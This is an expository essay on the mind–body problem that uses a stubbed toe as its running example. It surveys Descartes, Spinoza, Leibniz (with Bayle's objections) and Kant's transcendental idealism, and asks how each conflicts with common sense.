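# Panpsychism, transcendental idealism and other compromise views of mind and body, and their conflicts with common sense

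## Mind, body and what common sense says about them

The mind–body problem is the question of how thoughts, feelings and sensations relate to the physical world, especially to the brain and body of the person who has them. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups. Materialists, many of whom now call themselves physicalists, hold that everything, including the mind, is fundamentally physical. Substance dualists hold that a person is a material body together with an immaterial mind or soul. Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental and that material things depend on minds or experiences.

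Materialism has been the majority view among philosophers since about the 1960s. But for nearly four centuries many philosophers, including some of the most famous, have found none of the three standard views satisfactory and have looked for a position between or beyond them. Some have proposed that even the smallest particles have experience (panpsychism). Immanuel Kant proposed that space and time are forms that our own minds impose on things (transcendental idealism). Most people find these ideas very odd when they first hear them. It is harder to say whether they are any odder than the standard three, and whether oddness should count against a theory of mind at all.

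### A stubbed toe

Someone walking barefoot across a garden stubs a toe on a stone, feels pain and hops on the other foot. Hardly anyone would find this puzzling, because there was a stone in the grass, hitting it hurt, and the pain made the walker hop. René Descartes, the French philosopher whose dualism set the terms of the modern debate, started from much the same picture. In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641) he recalled that, before he began to doubt, he had believed he had a body among many other bodies that could help or harm it, and that he had felt the help as pleasure and the harm as pain.

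Materialists hold that the stone is a lump of matter and the pain is something going on in the walker's nervous system, but they disagree about what. Identity theorists take pain to be a particular kind of neural activity, and their standard example is the firing of C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre. Functionalists take pain to be whatever state does the job of pain, regardless of what the creature is made of. That job is roughly to register damage and get the creature away from it. Either view easily explains the hop, because it makes the pain one of the bodily events that lead to it.

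The word "physical" needs a careful definition. *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (Schwitzgebel 2014) counts the chemical elements, and whatever particles, waves or fields make them up, as material so long as they are not intrinsically mental. Without that condition, someone who thought that electrons have feelings could count as a materialist. Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023), reaches a similar definition from a dilemma that Carl Hempel raised in 1969. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, materialism is almost certainly false, since today's physics is incomplete and in places wrong. If it means whatever the finished physics of the future will describe, materialism is empty, since for all anyone knows that physics will include souls. Mørch avoids both problems by requiring that the finished physics be roughly continuous with today's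 and that consciousness not be among its basic ingredients.

The main problem for materialism is explaining why pain accompanies this brain activity at all. Neuroscientists can find out which brain states go with which feelings. But Mørch argues (following David Chalmers, the Australian philosopher who named this the "hard problem") that they explain only functions, by finding the mechanisms that perform them. The way a stubbed toe feels doesn't seem to be a function. Someone could know the whole route from toe to brain and back and still wonder why it hurts rather than tickles or feels like nothing. Philosophers have built a formal argument against materialism on the premise that we can conceive of the same process with no feeling at all. Materialists have many replies, but Mørch suspects they are persuaded mainly by the strength of the case for their own view.

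### Souls and causal closure

Substance dualists hold that the stone and the toe are material and the pain belongs to the soul. Descartes described pains, hunger and thirst as confused modes of thinking that arise from the "intermingling" of mind and body. He still held that the two are distinct, because a body always has parts and a mind has none, so losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind.

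Dualists also want to say that the pain, in the soul, caused the hop. Most of the case against them rests on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that was enough to bring it about without help. (The words "that has a cause" leave room for quantum events that may happen by pure chance.) The hop seems to fit this principle. The leg muscles contract because of a signal down a nerve, the signal comes from cells in the brain, those cells fire because others did, and so on back to the nerve endings in the toe, and no step seems to need a soul.

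Closure alone doesn't rule out the soul, because an event can have two causes, each sufficient, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment. The argument needs a further premise, that human behaviour does not always have two sufficient causes. Most philosophers grant it, since otherwise the same coincidence would occur with every movement anyone makes. A dualist who won't accept the coincidence can deny closure and hold that souls make brain cells do what they would not otherwise have done. Or the dualist can accept epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. On that view, the pain in the walker's toe does not cause the hop. Materialists think it much simpler to let the pain be one of the brain events already in the causal chain.

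The evidence for closure comes mainly from physiology. Researchers have explained much of what nerve cells do without ever needing a non-physical cause. The argument from the conservation of energy, which many people cite first, is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) includes a reply from the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who suggested in 1925 that a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without adding any. Lynne Rudder Baker held that everyday explanations by what people want and feel are so well entrenched that, if they conflict with closure, we should reject closure. Nobody has traced every causal link between a toe and a hop, either, so a gap could still turn up. Closure is therefore a well-supported generalisation about bodies rather than a proven law, but the support is strong enough that nearly every later theory of mind has had to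 accept it, avoid it or openly deny it.

### The stone in the grass

Closure is less of a problem for idealists. The best-known idealist, the Irish bishop George Berkeley, argued in the early eighteenth century that physical objects are just collections of perceptions. On his view, the stone is the grey patch, the cold and the hardness, the pain is another experience alongside these, and the hop is what the walker feels and the neighbours see. Mørch points out that if this is right, the physiologists' evidence shows only that perceptions follow one another in regular ways, and there is no separate chain of physical causes for the pain to interfere with.

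But the walker hadn't seen the stone. Hardly anyone stubs a toe on something in plain view, so an idealist owes some account of what was lying in the grass the moment before. Berkeley's answer was that God perceives everything all the time. John Stuart Mill, in the nineteenth century, preferred to say that a physical object is a "permanent possibility" of sensation: the stone was there in the sense that anyone who looked would have seen it. Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, objects that Mill's answer leaves far too much unexplained. A thing looks one way from here, a related way from over there, and much the same tomorrow. If there is a single object behind these appearances, it accounts for all of them. If there isn't, each possible appearance is a separate basic fact, and it is a mystery why they agree. (Chalmers also describes a kind of idealism on which the world does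 exist independently of observers, though its inner nature is mental. That kind escapes this particular objection and meets others.)

The eighteenth-century critic Samuel Johnson kicked a stone and announced that he had refuted Berkeley's idealism. The kick didn't refute it, because Berkeley never doubted that kicking a stone produces a feeling of resistance. But Schwitzgebel observes that it is hard to think of a better experiment. Using an instrument wouldn't help, because an idealist will count its reading as one more perception.

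### Compromise views and rejection views

A compromise view is meant to keep what is right in two or more of the three classic views. According to property dualism, for example, there is one kind of thing, such as a living brain, with two basic kinds of property, physical and experiential. Like materialism, it does without souls, and like dualism, it does not reduce pain to nerve signals. A rejection view denies that the question of which classic view is true has a real answer, perhaps because the question rests on a confusion, or because words like "material" and "mental" lose their meaning when philosophers stretch them that far. This is more radical than agnosticism, which holds that there is a fact about whether the walker has a soul but that nobody can find it out.

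Together with the classic three, compromise and rejection views cover every possibility. If none of the classic three is true, the question has either some other true answer or no true answer, and rejection views assert the latter. Any other true answer would be a positive account of how mind and matter fit together, and so a compromise in a fairly relaxed sense of the word. Even a philosopher who holds that both are made of some third stuff grants each some reality and treats neither as basic.

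The logic is this easy because the last group contains every view that doesn't fit the other three. Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, calls it a grab-bag, and its members often have little else in common. In 1925 Broad tried a more informative classification. He drew up a four-by-four grid, asking whether mind and matter were each basic, emergent, reducible to something else or an illusion, and then eliminated candidates one at a time. Chalmers, in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, reports that three survived, and on two of them the underlying substance is neutral, neither mental nor physical. So even a classification that lists every option separately can end up favouring compromise views.

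### Common sense and the bizarre

People who call a theory of mind absurd usually mean that it conflicts with common sense. Schwitzgebel calls a position contrary to common sense, and therefore bizarre, if most people without special training on the issue confidently, but perhaps only implicitly, believe it to be false. The definition includes implicit beliefs because few people have ever considered whether a stone still exists when no one is looking, though they would be astonished to learn that it didn't. It requires confidence because a view can be unpopular without being bizarre. Bare materialism may be such a view. People in many cultures seem inclined to think that they are more than matter, but it is hard to tell how firmly they believe this, and researchers have begun to ask them. Common sense also changes over time, as it did after most people thought it ridiculous that the Earth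 goes round the Sun.

A bizarre claim can be true. According to the theory of relativity, if one of two twins makes a round trip at four-fifths of the speed of light and returns after ten years have passed on Earth, the traveller will have aged six. Nearly everyone without training in physics would confidently deny that this could happen, which makes the claim bizarre in Schwitzgebel's sense. Yet it is true, and physicists have measured the effect on a tiny scale by flying atomic clocks around the world.

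That still leaves common sense some authority. Schwitzgebel treats it as the starting point of inquiry, and thinks that leaving it takes compelling evidence of the kind physicists have for relativity. Without that evidence, a bizarre belief, such as that the world came into existence five minutes ago, is merely a wild one. It is much less clear that anybody has evidence of that quality in the metaphysics of mind. Philosophers nonetheless cite the strangeness of panpsychism or idealism as if it were a strong reason to prefer something else. In *Is Crazyism Obvious* (2013), Schwitzgebel objects that this looks unfair if every well-developed theory conflicts with common sense somewhere. Schwitzgebel thinks they all do, and that none has enough support to compel belief.

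### Three questions for any theory

A theory of mind can seem sensible for as long as it stays vague. Schwitzgebel names the matters on which a detailed one has to commit itself: mind–body causation, the scope of mentality and fundamental ontology, meaning what there basically is. Put in terms that the barefoot walker would recognise, they become three test questions:

- Does the mind make a difference to what the body does?
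- Which things have minds?
- Do ordinary objects exist as we take them to, whether or not anyone perceives them?

People ordinarily have no doubt that the mind affects what the body does. They get an ice pack because their ankle hurts, and if pains and decisions never made anybody act, it would be hard to see why anyone should be praised or blamed for anything. Most people are also sure that people and dogs have minds and that stones don't, but they are unsure about cases in between, such as snails. Nearly everybody assumes that a stone found in the grass was there before anyone saw it.

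Most of the argument since Descartes has been about what the mind does to the body, but a theory can agree with common sense about that and still conflict with it elsewhere. Descartes agreed with common sense that the mind moves the body. But he also held that animals have no more feeling than clockwork, so a dog that stubs a paw and yelps is not in pain. His opponents pictured him throwing a cat out of a window to make the point. Other dualists can attribute feeling to more creatures, but Schwitzgebel argues that all their options are bad. If everything has a soul, so does a lone hydrogen atom. If only some things do, either there is a sharp line somewhere, perhaps between toads and frogs, or some creatures half-have a soul, and it's hard to know what that would mean.

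Materialists hold that the pain is physical, so it can cause behavior, but they still have to say which things can feel pain. If pain is one particular kind of brain activity, an octopus probably can't feel any. If pain is whatever plays the right causal role, then a large enough contraption of beer cans and wire, connected in the right way, could be in agony. Berkeley can easily explain how pain leads to hopping, but he has trouble accounting for the stone.

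There is a general reason why these compromise views conflict with common sense. It is puzzling how mind acts on body because the two are so different, and the obvious remedy is to make them less different. Someone who does this by making bodies depend on minds has to explain what a person hits when they stub a toe on a stone. Putting a little experience into matter itself allows the pain to be one of the causes that lead from the stubbed toe to the movement of the leg, but anyone who takes this approach has to say whether the stone felt anything too.

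## Spinoza and Leibniz, 1643 to 1716

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul can move a body. Descartes had described the soul as a thinking thing without extension, meaning that it takes up no space. Elisabeth pointed out that the way a thing moves seems to depend on how hard and in what manner something pushes it, and on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. But a thing has to touch another to push it, and has to be extended to have a shape. She also asked Descartes to define what the soul is, apart from what it does. Stencil argues in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul* (2023) that her objection goes beyond the problem of interaction.

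Descartes replied in letters that Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English as *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2009). He thought she was applying the wrong idea. In his view, we have one basic notion for bodies, another for the soul and another for their union, and we go wrong if we try to understand how a soul moves a body by thinking of how one body pushes another. He compared the soul to weight, which many people then took to be a quality in a rock that carries it towards the centre of the Earth. They accepted this easily, without imagining that the weight pushes the rock as a hand would. Descartes thought the theory was false, but he thought people found it easy to accept because they already knew, from their own case, what it is for something to move a body without touching it.

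Elisabeth was not persuaded. She answered that if weight doesn't really work like that, the example is a reason to doubt that anything immaterial moves bodies. She would sooner accept that the soul has matter and extension. Descartes told her she was free to think of it that way, since this is just thinking of the soul as united with the body. He wrote that people who never philosophise have no doubt that soul and body act on each other, but that philosophers struggle because they try to conceive of the two as both one thing and two things at once, which is contradictory. Elisabeth wrote back that her senses showed her *that* the soul moves the body but not *how*. Nobody has found a reply from Descartes.

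Elisabeth of Bohemia's argument assumes that a body moves only when something touches it. Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, described bodies that attract one another across empty space, and physicists eventually got used to the idea. The need for contact is therefore no longer a good reason to reject souls, and opponents of dualism now rely on causal closure. Her complaint that Descartes had not explained how the soul moves the body has lasted better. He replied that everyone experiences the union of soul and body, which she had never denied.

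Baruch Spinoza and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both tried to keep mind and body while giving up the idea that either acts on the other. They therefore needed another explanation of why pain reliably follows a stubbed toe.

### One substance, two attributes

The Dutch philosopher Spinoza wrote his *Ethics*, published in 1677 shortly after his death, like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered proofs. He defines a substance as something that exists in itself and can be conceived without reference to anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as a substance's essence. Spinoza argues that no two substances can share an attribute and that God has every attribute, so a second substance would have none left. There is therefore only one substance, which he calls God or nature. Everything else is a mode of it, roughly as a wrinkle is a mode of a carpet. Human beings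 know two of its attributes, thought and extension.

In Part II, Proposition 7 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza claims that ideas have the same order and connection as things. His proof rests on the axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. So wherever one thing causes another, the idea of the effect depends on the idea of the cause, and the chain of ideas matches the chain of things. He holds that they match because they are a single chain. A circle in nature and the idea of that circle are one thing, which we can consider as extended or as thought. Later philosophers have called this view dual-aspect monism.

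In Part III, Proposition 2, Spinoza concludes that the body cannot make the mind think and the mind cannot make the body move. When the walker hits the stone, a disturbance travels up the nerves and the leg jerks. Under the attribute of thought, the idea of the blow, which the walker feels as pain, leads to a wish to lift the foot. Spinoza knew his readers would be sure that they speak or keep silent because they decide to. He answered that nobody has yet discovered the limits of what a body can do by its own laws, and that sleepwalkers do things that astonish them when they wake. He wrote that people think their decisions are free because they are aware of their actions and ignorant of the causes.

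If the pain *is* the disturbance in the nerves, and the disturbance makes the leg jerk, it seems to follow that the pain makes the leg jerk. Spinoza can avoid this conclusion only by holding that one thing causes another under an attribute, never simply as the thing it is. In *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Substance* (2009), Yitzhak Melamed gives the example of a person who can interact causally with a flamingo when considered as a body, but only with ideas when considered as a mind. This is consistent, but it isn't how we ordinarily think about causes. If the man in the red hat broke the window and he is the mayor, we conclude that the mayor broke it.

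Spinoza also takes the human mind to be the idea of the human body. Every other body has an idea too, so in a note to Proposition 13 of the second part of the *Ethics* he concludes that all things are animate, though in different degrees. The degree depends on how many things a body can do and undergo at once, so a dog is much more animate than a stone. Descartes had thought of animals as machines, but Spinoza wrote that nobody who understands where minds come from can doubt that animals feel. He still thought that people may use animals as they please. It is much less clear that he thought a stone feels anything. He argues that God's mind contains an idea of the stone, but he needs a further step to make that idea an experience belonging to the stone.

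### God against God

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant refugee in Rotterdam, attacked Spinoza in his *Dictionnaire historique et critique* (1697). He started from the principle that modes don't do anything. When we say that the sweetness of honey tickles the tongue, we mean that the honey does. So if people are modes of God, as Spinoza held, it is really God who does whatever we say people do. Bayle concluded that it would be false to say that the Germans killed ten thousand Turks, unless we meant that God modified into Germans killed God modified into ten thousand Turks. God would also beg favours of himself, refuse them, and send himself to the scaffold.

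Bayle thought Spinoza's claim that people are modes of God was contradictory as well as monstrous. At any moment one person wants what another doesn't, so God would both want and not want the same thing, and Bayle compared such a being to a square circle. In 1969 Edwin Curley tried to defend Spinoza by arguing that when he calls a man a mode of God, he means only that God is the man's cause. Bayle had already considered that reading, and objected that it would mean Spinoza had gone to great trouble to reach a view everyone knows. Melamed also rejects it, partly because Spinoza takes care to prove that nothing else can produce a substance, which he would not have needed to prove if "substance" simply meant something without an outside cause.

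Melamed's own answer is that God has the opposed properties in different respects. If Napoleon loves honey and Josephine hates it, God loves it insofar as he is Napoleon and hates it insofar as he is Josephine. Douglas (2018), in *Quatenus and Spinoza's Monism*, objects that "insofar as" doesn't remove a contradiction by itself. A number cannot be both even and odd, even if we add that it is even as a composite number and odd as a prime one. Douglas finds the missing support in logic books that Spinoza could have read, which allow a thing to have a property in some respect without having it outright. The later Port-Royal Logic does not allow this, and Douglas thinks Bayle was probably reasoning in its terms.

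Spinoza also insists that God has no parts, which raises a further problem, because a flag can be red at one end and white at the other only if it has two ends. Melamed replies that the modes do have parts. Napoleon's body is part of the totality of bodies, and only that totality belongs to God as a whole. Together with Douglas's logic, this is probably enough to show that Spinoza does not contradict himself.

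It helps much less with the battle. Bayle remarked that we can make sense of wars because we suppose the people fighting them are distinct from one another. Spinoza can allow that the Germans and the Turks are as distinct as two waves, but on his view only one thing is doing the fighting. He also wouldn't have minded making God the author of the killing. Melamed explains that, for Spinoza, we call a murderer evil by comparing him with our general idea of a human being, and God makes no such comparisons. So Spinoza defends his view by accepting a conclusion that most people would confidently reject.

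### Leibniz's simple substances

Leibniz, the German mathematician and diplomat who developed calculus independently of Newton, published his alternative in 1695 as *A New System of the Nature and Communication of Substances*. He gave a fuller account in a 1714 essay now known as the *Monadology*, a title Heinrich Koehler added to a German translation in 1720.

*The Monadology* begins with an argument about things with parts, such as stones. Leibniz says a compound is nothing but a collection, so if there are compounds, there must be simple things that make them up. Whatever is extended has parts, so the simple things have no extension or shape, and they cannot fall apart. He calls them monads. They differ from the atoms of physics, since he thinks every bit of matter, however small, has smaller bits inside it.

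The doubtful premise in Leibniz's argument is that something simple must exist. Perhaps a stone has parts, which have parts, and so on forever. Leibniz rules this out because he thinks a heap gets whatever reality it has from its members, so if every member were also a heap, there would be no source for that reality. A critic can reply that each heap may get its reality from its own members, without end.

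If monads have no shape or size, they must have qualities of some other kind. Leibniz thinks our only model for these is our own mind, which is one thing yet represents many. He doubts that matter could do this. He imagines a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concludes that every monad perceives, and that each represents the whole universe from its own point of view.

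Leibniz did not think that every monad is conscious. He criticized Descartes's followers for overlooking unconscious perceptions. Each voice in a crowd, for example, adds to the roar we hear, though we can't pick it out. He thought musical harmony pleases us because the soul counts the beats of the vibrating strings without noticing. Most monads have only such dim perceptions. A living body contains countless monads, and one of them, the dominant monad, represents that body more clearly than the others do. The walker's mind is the dominant monad of the walker's body. It has no smaller minds as parts, so Leibniz avoids the modern problem of how small minds could add up to a large one.

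Leibniz held that monads never act on one another. They agree because God gave each one, at its creation, a nature that would unfold in step with all the rest, which Leibniz called pre-established harmony. He compared soul and body to two clocks that always show the same time. Their maker might have linked the pendulums, as people ordinarily suppose that soul and body act on each other. Someone might keep correcting the clocks, as the occasionalists thought God produces pain whenever something strikes the body. Or the maker might have built each clock so well that it keeps perfect time alone, which was the explanation Leibniz preferred.

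### The dog and the stick

*Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (2010), which Bennett also edited, contains both men's arguments from 1697 to 1702. Bayle objected to Leibniz's view with the example of a hungry dog that is happily eating bread when someone hits it with a stick. Bayle could see why a blow should turn the dog's pleasure into pain. But if everything in the dog's soul comes from the soul itself, the dog would have felt the pain at that moment even if nobody had hit it, and Bayle could not understand this.

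In his published reply, Leibniz said he did not remember claiming any such thing. He argued that God foresaw the blow and so gave the dog a soul that would feel pain at that moment. In the natural course of things, then, the dog would not feel the pain without the blow. In his private notes he admitted that if God had cancelled the blow but left the soul unchanged, the dog would still have felt the pain. Bayle's inference was therefore correct, though Leibniz held that the situation would never arise.

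Bayle also asked how a thing without parts could change by itself. An atom alone in empty space would move in a straight line for ever, and he thought a simple soul that began in pleasure should likewise go on feeling it. Leibniz answered that a thing can follow a single law without always doing the same thing, just as a parabola follows one law while its direction keeps changing. He held that the soul has many perceptions at once, although it has no parts. The man creeping up behind the dog is already affecting the dog's body slightly, and its soul registers this without noticing, so the pain grows out of earlier perceptions. When Bayle wondered why a soul would make itself suffer, Leibniz replied that a change can come from within the soul without the soul's choosing it. These are good answers, and Bayle half conceded that the theory of unnoticed perceptions might eventually remove the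 difficulty.

Leibniz defended his account of the body more successfully. Bayle argued that, on this account, God could have destroyed Julius Caesar's soul the day after creating it, and Caesar's body would still have gone to the Senate and spoken the same words. Leibniz saw nothing strange in this, because a good enough craftsman can build a mechanical servant that carries out years of orders set in advance. Bayle compared such a body to a ship that sails itself for years, avoiding every rock and finding harbour in every storm. Leibniz thought a sufficiently intelligent builder could make such a ship. But his account depends on God being that builder, because without God the agreement between every pain and every injury would be an enormous coincidence. A reader who doesn't already believe in such a God therefore has little reason to accept the harmony.

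Leibniz did not think this strangeness counted against his view. He wrote that on such questions ordinary people's notions shouldn't outweigh conclusions that are certain. That would be fair if his conclusions were certain, but they rest on the disputed argument for simple things.

### What the walker would have to accept

Both philosophers can accept causal closure. Leibniz said that everything happens in the body as if there were no soul, and in the soul as if there were no body. Spinoza stays closer to common sense about the hop, since on his view the pain and the nervous disturbance are one event, and nobody could remove the pain and leave the rest. On Leibniz's view, God at least could. To preserve the ordinary way of talking, Leibniz allows in the *Monadology* that one creature "acts on" another when it contains the reason for what happens in the other. The walker's pain acts on the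 leg in this sense because God took the pain into account when arranging the leg. Leibniz calls this influence merely ideal, but an ordinary person who says they hopped because it hurt means more than that.

Spinoza and Leibniz both attribute minds to far more things than most people do, though in different ways. Spinoza holds that a stone is itself animate to some slight degree. Leibniz holds that it isn't, because it has no dominant monad and is only a collection of things that perceive, like a flock of sheep. Leibniz also accepted that if animals have souls and souls have no parts, then the soul of every insect is indestructible, as are the souls of the thousands of tiny creatures that a microscope reveals in a drop of liquid. Bayle found this appalling and asked what we were to do with all these souls. Leibniz asked in return what anyone does with atoms, and added that only reasoning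 souls keep the memory of who they are. Des Chene (2005), in *Bayle's Rorarius*, thinks that Bayle found Leibniz's view of animals attractive and rejected it only because he could not accept pre-established harmony.

For Spinoza, the stone is a real piece of the extended world. It was there before the walker arrived and would be there if nobody ever came. He denies only that it is a thing in its own right, any more than a wrinkle is. Leibniz departs further from common sense. His monads have no size, so no number of them could fill the space that the stone seems to fill. He concludes that bodies are well-founded appearances, like a rainbow, which exists only in the way that many droplets look to an observer. Space, for him, is only an order among things that exist together, and time an order among things that succeed one another. He distinguishes waking life from a dream by the fact that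 real appearances always obey the rules of mathematics. Because monads underlie the appearance of the stone, he can say, as Berkeley cannot, that something other than perceptions of the stone was there before the walker stubbed a toe. But no monad has the hardness or shape that the walker blames for the pain.

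## Kant's transcendental idealism and its readers since 1781

Leibniz thought that our senses give us a blurred view of things as they really are. He held that what looks like a stone is a great many monads, and that we would see this if we could perceive clearly enough. Immanuel Kant, a professor in Königsberg, Prussia, learned philosophy from Leibniz's followers and came to think that they had misunderstood perception altogether. He argued that even if we saw the stone perfectly clearly, we would still know only how it appears to creatures with senses like ours.

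Kant set out his alternative, transcendental idealism, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which he published in 1781 and revised heavily for a second edition in 1787. It is the view that space, time and the objects in them are appearances shaped by our minds, and that we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Kant uses "transcendental" for questions about what makes our knowledge possible, not for anything mystical. Nicholas Stang, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, thinks readers probably agree less about what this view means than about any other major question about Kant.

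### Space, time and geometry

Kant starts from the fact that we learn about particular things only when they affect us. He calls our capacity to be affected "sensibility", and the direct awareness of a thing that we get through it "intuition". Then he asks what remains in our perception of a body when we leave out both our thoughts about it and our sensations of it. With the stone in the grass, we would leave out thoughts such as that it is a substance and can exert a force, and sensations such as its hardness and grey colour. Its shape and size would remain. Kant thinks these belong to the form in which we receive sensations, and he has several arguments that we don't get this form from the sensations themselves.

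To perceive two stones as side by side, we must already represent them in space, so we couldn't have acquired the idea of space by comparing such perceptions. We can imagine a space with nothing in it, but we can't imagine there being no space. There is also only one space. A particular stone is an example of the general concept *stone*, but the space inside a kitchen is a part of space, not an example of it. Kant concludes that our awareness of space is an intuition, and that we have it *a priori*, meaning independently of experience.

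Kant relies most on geometry. He thought geometers know for certain that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. They can't learn this by analysing the concepts of *two* and *straight line*, which contain nothing about enclosing a space, or from experience, which shows only how things have been so far and never how they must be. Kant concludes that we can know in advance how objects will be laid out, including objects nobody has perceived, because the layout comes from us. Every stone we ever perceive will obey geometry because our sensibility will present it in a space of that kind. If space belonged to stones independently of us, we could learn their geometry only from experience.

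In the nineteenth century mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which Kant's example is false, and Einstein's general theory of relativity of 1915 uses one of them. Light follows the straightest possible path, yet two rays from a distant galaxy can pass on either side of a massive object and meet again at a telescope. So geometers did not have the certain knowledge Kant thought they had, and his argument fails in its original form. A defender can still use his other arguments, because we may need *some* space to perceive stones as outside us, whatever its geometry, but that is a weaker reason for thinking that space comes from us.

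Kant says much the same about time, which he takes to be the form in which we are aware of our own mental states. He reports that intelligent readers all made the same objection: even if the outer world is only an appearance, our thoughts really do change, and change takes time, so time is real. Kant agreed that time is real, but only as the form of our awareness of ourselves. Some other being might be aware of the same states with no before or after. It follows that our own minds, as we observe them, are appearances too. When the walker feels the pain and then decides to hop, the order of these events belongs to how the walker's mind appears to the walker.

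### The rainbow and the rain

Leibniz had compared bodies to a rainbow, and Kant uses the same example to explain where he goes further. We ordinarily say that a rainbow is a mere appearance and the raindrops are what is really there. Kant accepts this as a claim within physics, since the rainbow depends on where the observer stands and the drops don't. But if we ask what exists apart from human sensibility, the drops are appearances as well, and so are their round shape and the space they fall through.

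This is what Kant means by calling space empirically real and transcendentally ideal. Suppose the stone lies two metres from the garden gate. The neighbours can check this with a tape measure, and anyone who thinks the stone is next to the gate is wrong. The distance is real for daily life and science, but Kant thinks there are no distances between things as they are apart from perceivers like us. He finds the same ambiguity in the phrase "outside us". The stone is outside the walker in the sense that it is somewhere else in space, but not in the sense that it is independent of human experience.

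Kant thought his idealism defended something everyone believes, that we know for certain there are stones. If stones exist entirely apart from us, as Descartes supposed, we have to infer them from our perceptions, as we infer a cause from its effect. One effect can have many possible causes, so we can never be sure. If stones are appearances, we need no inference, because a stone is then the kind of thing we perceive directly. The stone still exists when nobody is looking, because Kant counts as actual whatever the laws of nature connect with something we perceive. That includes the stone before anyone found it, and the magnetic matter that physicists of his time believed in but could not observe.

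Kant gave up the ordinary understanding of what it is for a stone to exist. He knew this, and called the belief that objects in space are things in themselves a "common prejudice".

### The antinomies

Kant also had an argument for transcendental idealism that doesn't depend on geometry. He thought that when we reason about the world as a whole we can prove contradictory conclusions, and he called these pairs of proofs antinomies. One of them concerns whether the world had a beginning. If it had none, then an infinite series of past events has been completed by now, which Kant thinks is impossible. If it did begin, then there was empty time beforehand, and nothing in empty time could make the world begin at one moment rather than another. A world that existed in itself would have to be either finite or infinite. Kant thinks he has refuted both, so he concludes that the world in space and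 time does not exist in itself. On his view, we can trace the past back as far as we like, but past events never form a complete whole that could be finite or infinite.

The conclusion follows only if both refutations succeed, and neither looks compelling now. The argument against an infinite past seems to rely on the picture of somebody setting out infinitely long ago and never arriving. But an infinite past has no starting point, and every event in it is a finite time away from today. The argument against a beginning assumes that empty time came before it, but time may have begun with the universe, as some cosmologists think.

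### What thinks

Kant applied all this to the soul in the chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* called the Paralogisms (fallacious arguments). There he criticized philosophers who tried to prove, from "I think" alone, that the soul is a simple and lasting substance. He called their best argument the "Achilles". If several beings each thought one word of a verse, nobody would be thinking the whole verse, so it seems that whatever thinks cannot have parts. Kant replied that nobody can prove this conclusion from concepts. For all we know, many things acting together could produce a single thought, as the motions of a body's parts add up to the motion of the body. We feel sure that a thinker must be a single thing because we imagine other thinkers by putting ourselves in their place, and each of us says "I". But the "I" seems simple only because the word doesn't describe what it refers to.

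Kant also denied that we can tell from our own consciousness whether we remain the same substance over time. One elastic ball can pass all its motion to the next, and if a row of substances passed on their thoughts and memories in the same way, the last would remember the whole history as its own. Kant rewrote the chapter for the second edition of 1787, and Kobe (2025), in *Das Paralogische der Kantischen Paralogismen*, argues that his position changed as well as his wording. In Kobe's reading, the 1781 text commits Kant to the view that the self is a substance in the world of appearances, whereas the 1787 text treats the "I" as only a formal feature of thinking, which is easier to defend.

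In the Paralogisms chapter of the 1781 *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argues that if matter were a thing in itself, it would have parts and so be quite unlike a simple soul. But he holds that matter is an appearance of something unknown, which is not itself extended, since extension belongs only to how it appears. So perhaps what we perceive as a body is in itself what thinks. In that case we could say, as people ordinarily do, that human beings think, instead of saying that souls do. Kant claims only that nobody is in a position to deny this. We are equally ignorant of what underlies a stone, and Bertrand Russell later turned this ignorance into a theory of matter.

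Elisabeth had asked how a soul without extension could move a body. Kant lists the same three answers that Leibniz had illustrated with his clocks, and calls direct influence the view of common sense. He thinks all three wrongly treat matter as something that exists just as we perceive it. On his view, bodies are one way in which unknown things appear to us and thoughts are another, so we have no reason to think that two unlike substances must make contact. We only have to ask how regular laws connect the perceptions of our outer senses with our awareness of ourselves, and Kant finds nothing strange in that connection. He says no one can answer the remaining question of how a thinking being comes to perceive anything in space at all.

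This weakens the argument from unlikeness, since pain and nerve signals may seem so different only because we are aware of them in different ways. It is less help with causal closure. Kant believed that every event in space and time follows by law from earlier events, so a physiologist who traces the walker's hop through the nerves should find a sufficient cause in the world of appearances, and it is hard to see what the pain contributes. Kant can suggest that one thing appears both as the pain and as the signal. This is close to Spinoza's answer, though Kant thought nobody could know it and Spinoza thought he could prove it.

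### The charge of Berkeleyan idealism

Christian Garve wrote the first review of the *Critique*, which its editor, J. G. H. Feder, shortened and rewrote before it appeared in Göttingen in 1782. They took Kant to be repeating Berkeley's view that bodies are collections of perceptions. This reading was uncharitable, but Kant had written that bodies are a species of our representations, and that the whole material world would disappear if we took away the thinking subject.

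Kant answered angrily in the *Prolegomena* (1783), a shorter introduction to his philosophy. He wrote that idealists hold that the senses give us nothing but illusion, whereas he held that bodies exist and that we perceive them directly. He added that his idealism concerned only the form of experience. On his view, the mind contributes space and time, but the content of our sensations comes from things independent of us. Stang explains that neither point clearly separates Kant from Berkeley. Berkeley never thought that bodies were illusions, and he thought that our sensations come from outside us, from God. Since Kant says we can't know what things in themselves are like, he can't rule out that God is the source of our sensations.

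For the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant added a short "Refutation of Idealism", aimed mainly at Descartes's doubts about the outer world. Kant argues that a walker who stubs a toe on a stone and hops can know that the pain came before the hop only by being aware of something lasting. Thoughts and feelings come and go, so the lasting thing must be outside the walker's mind, in space. If the argument works, nobody who knows the order of their own experiences can consistently doubt that there are stones. But Berkeley also accepted that there are stones, and the argument leaves open whether they depend on our experience.

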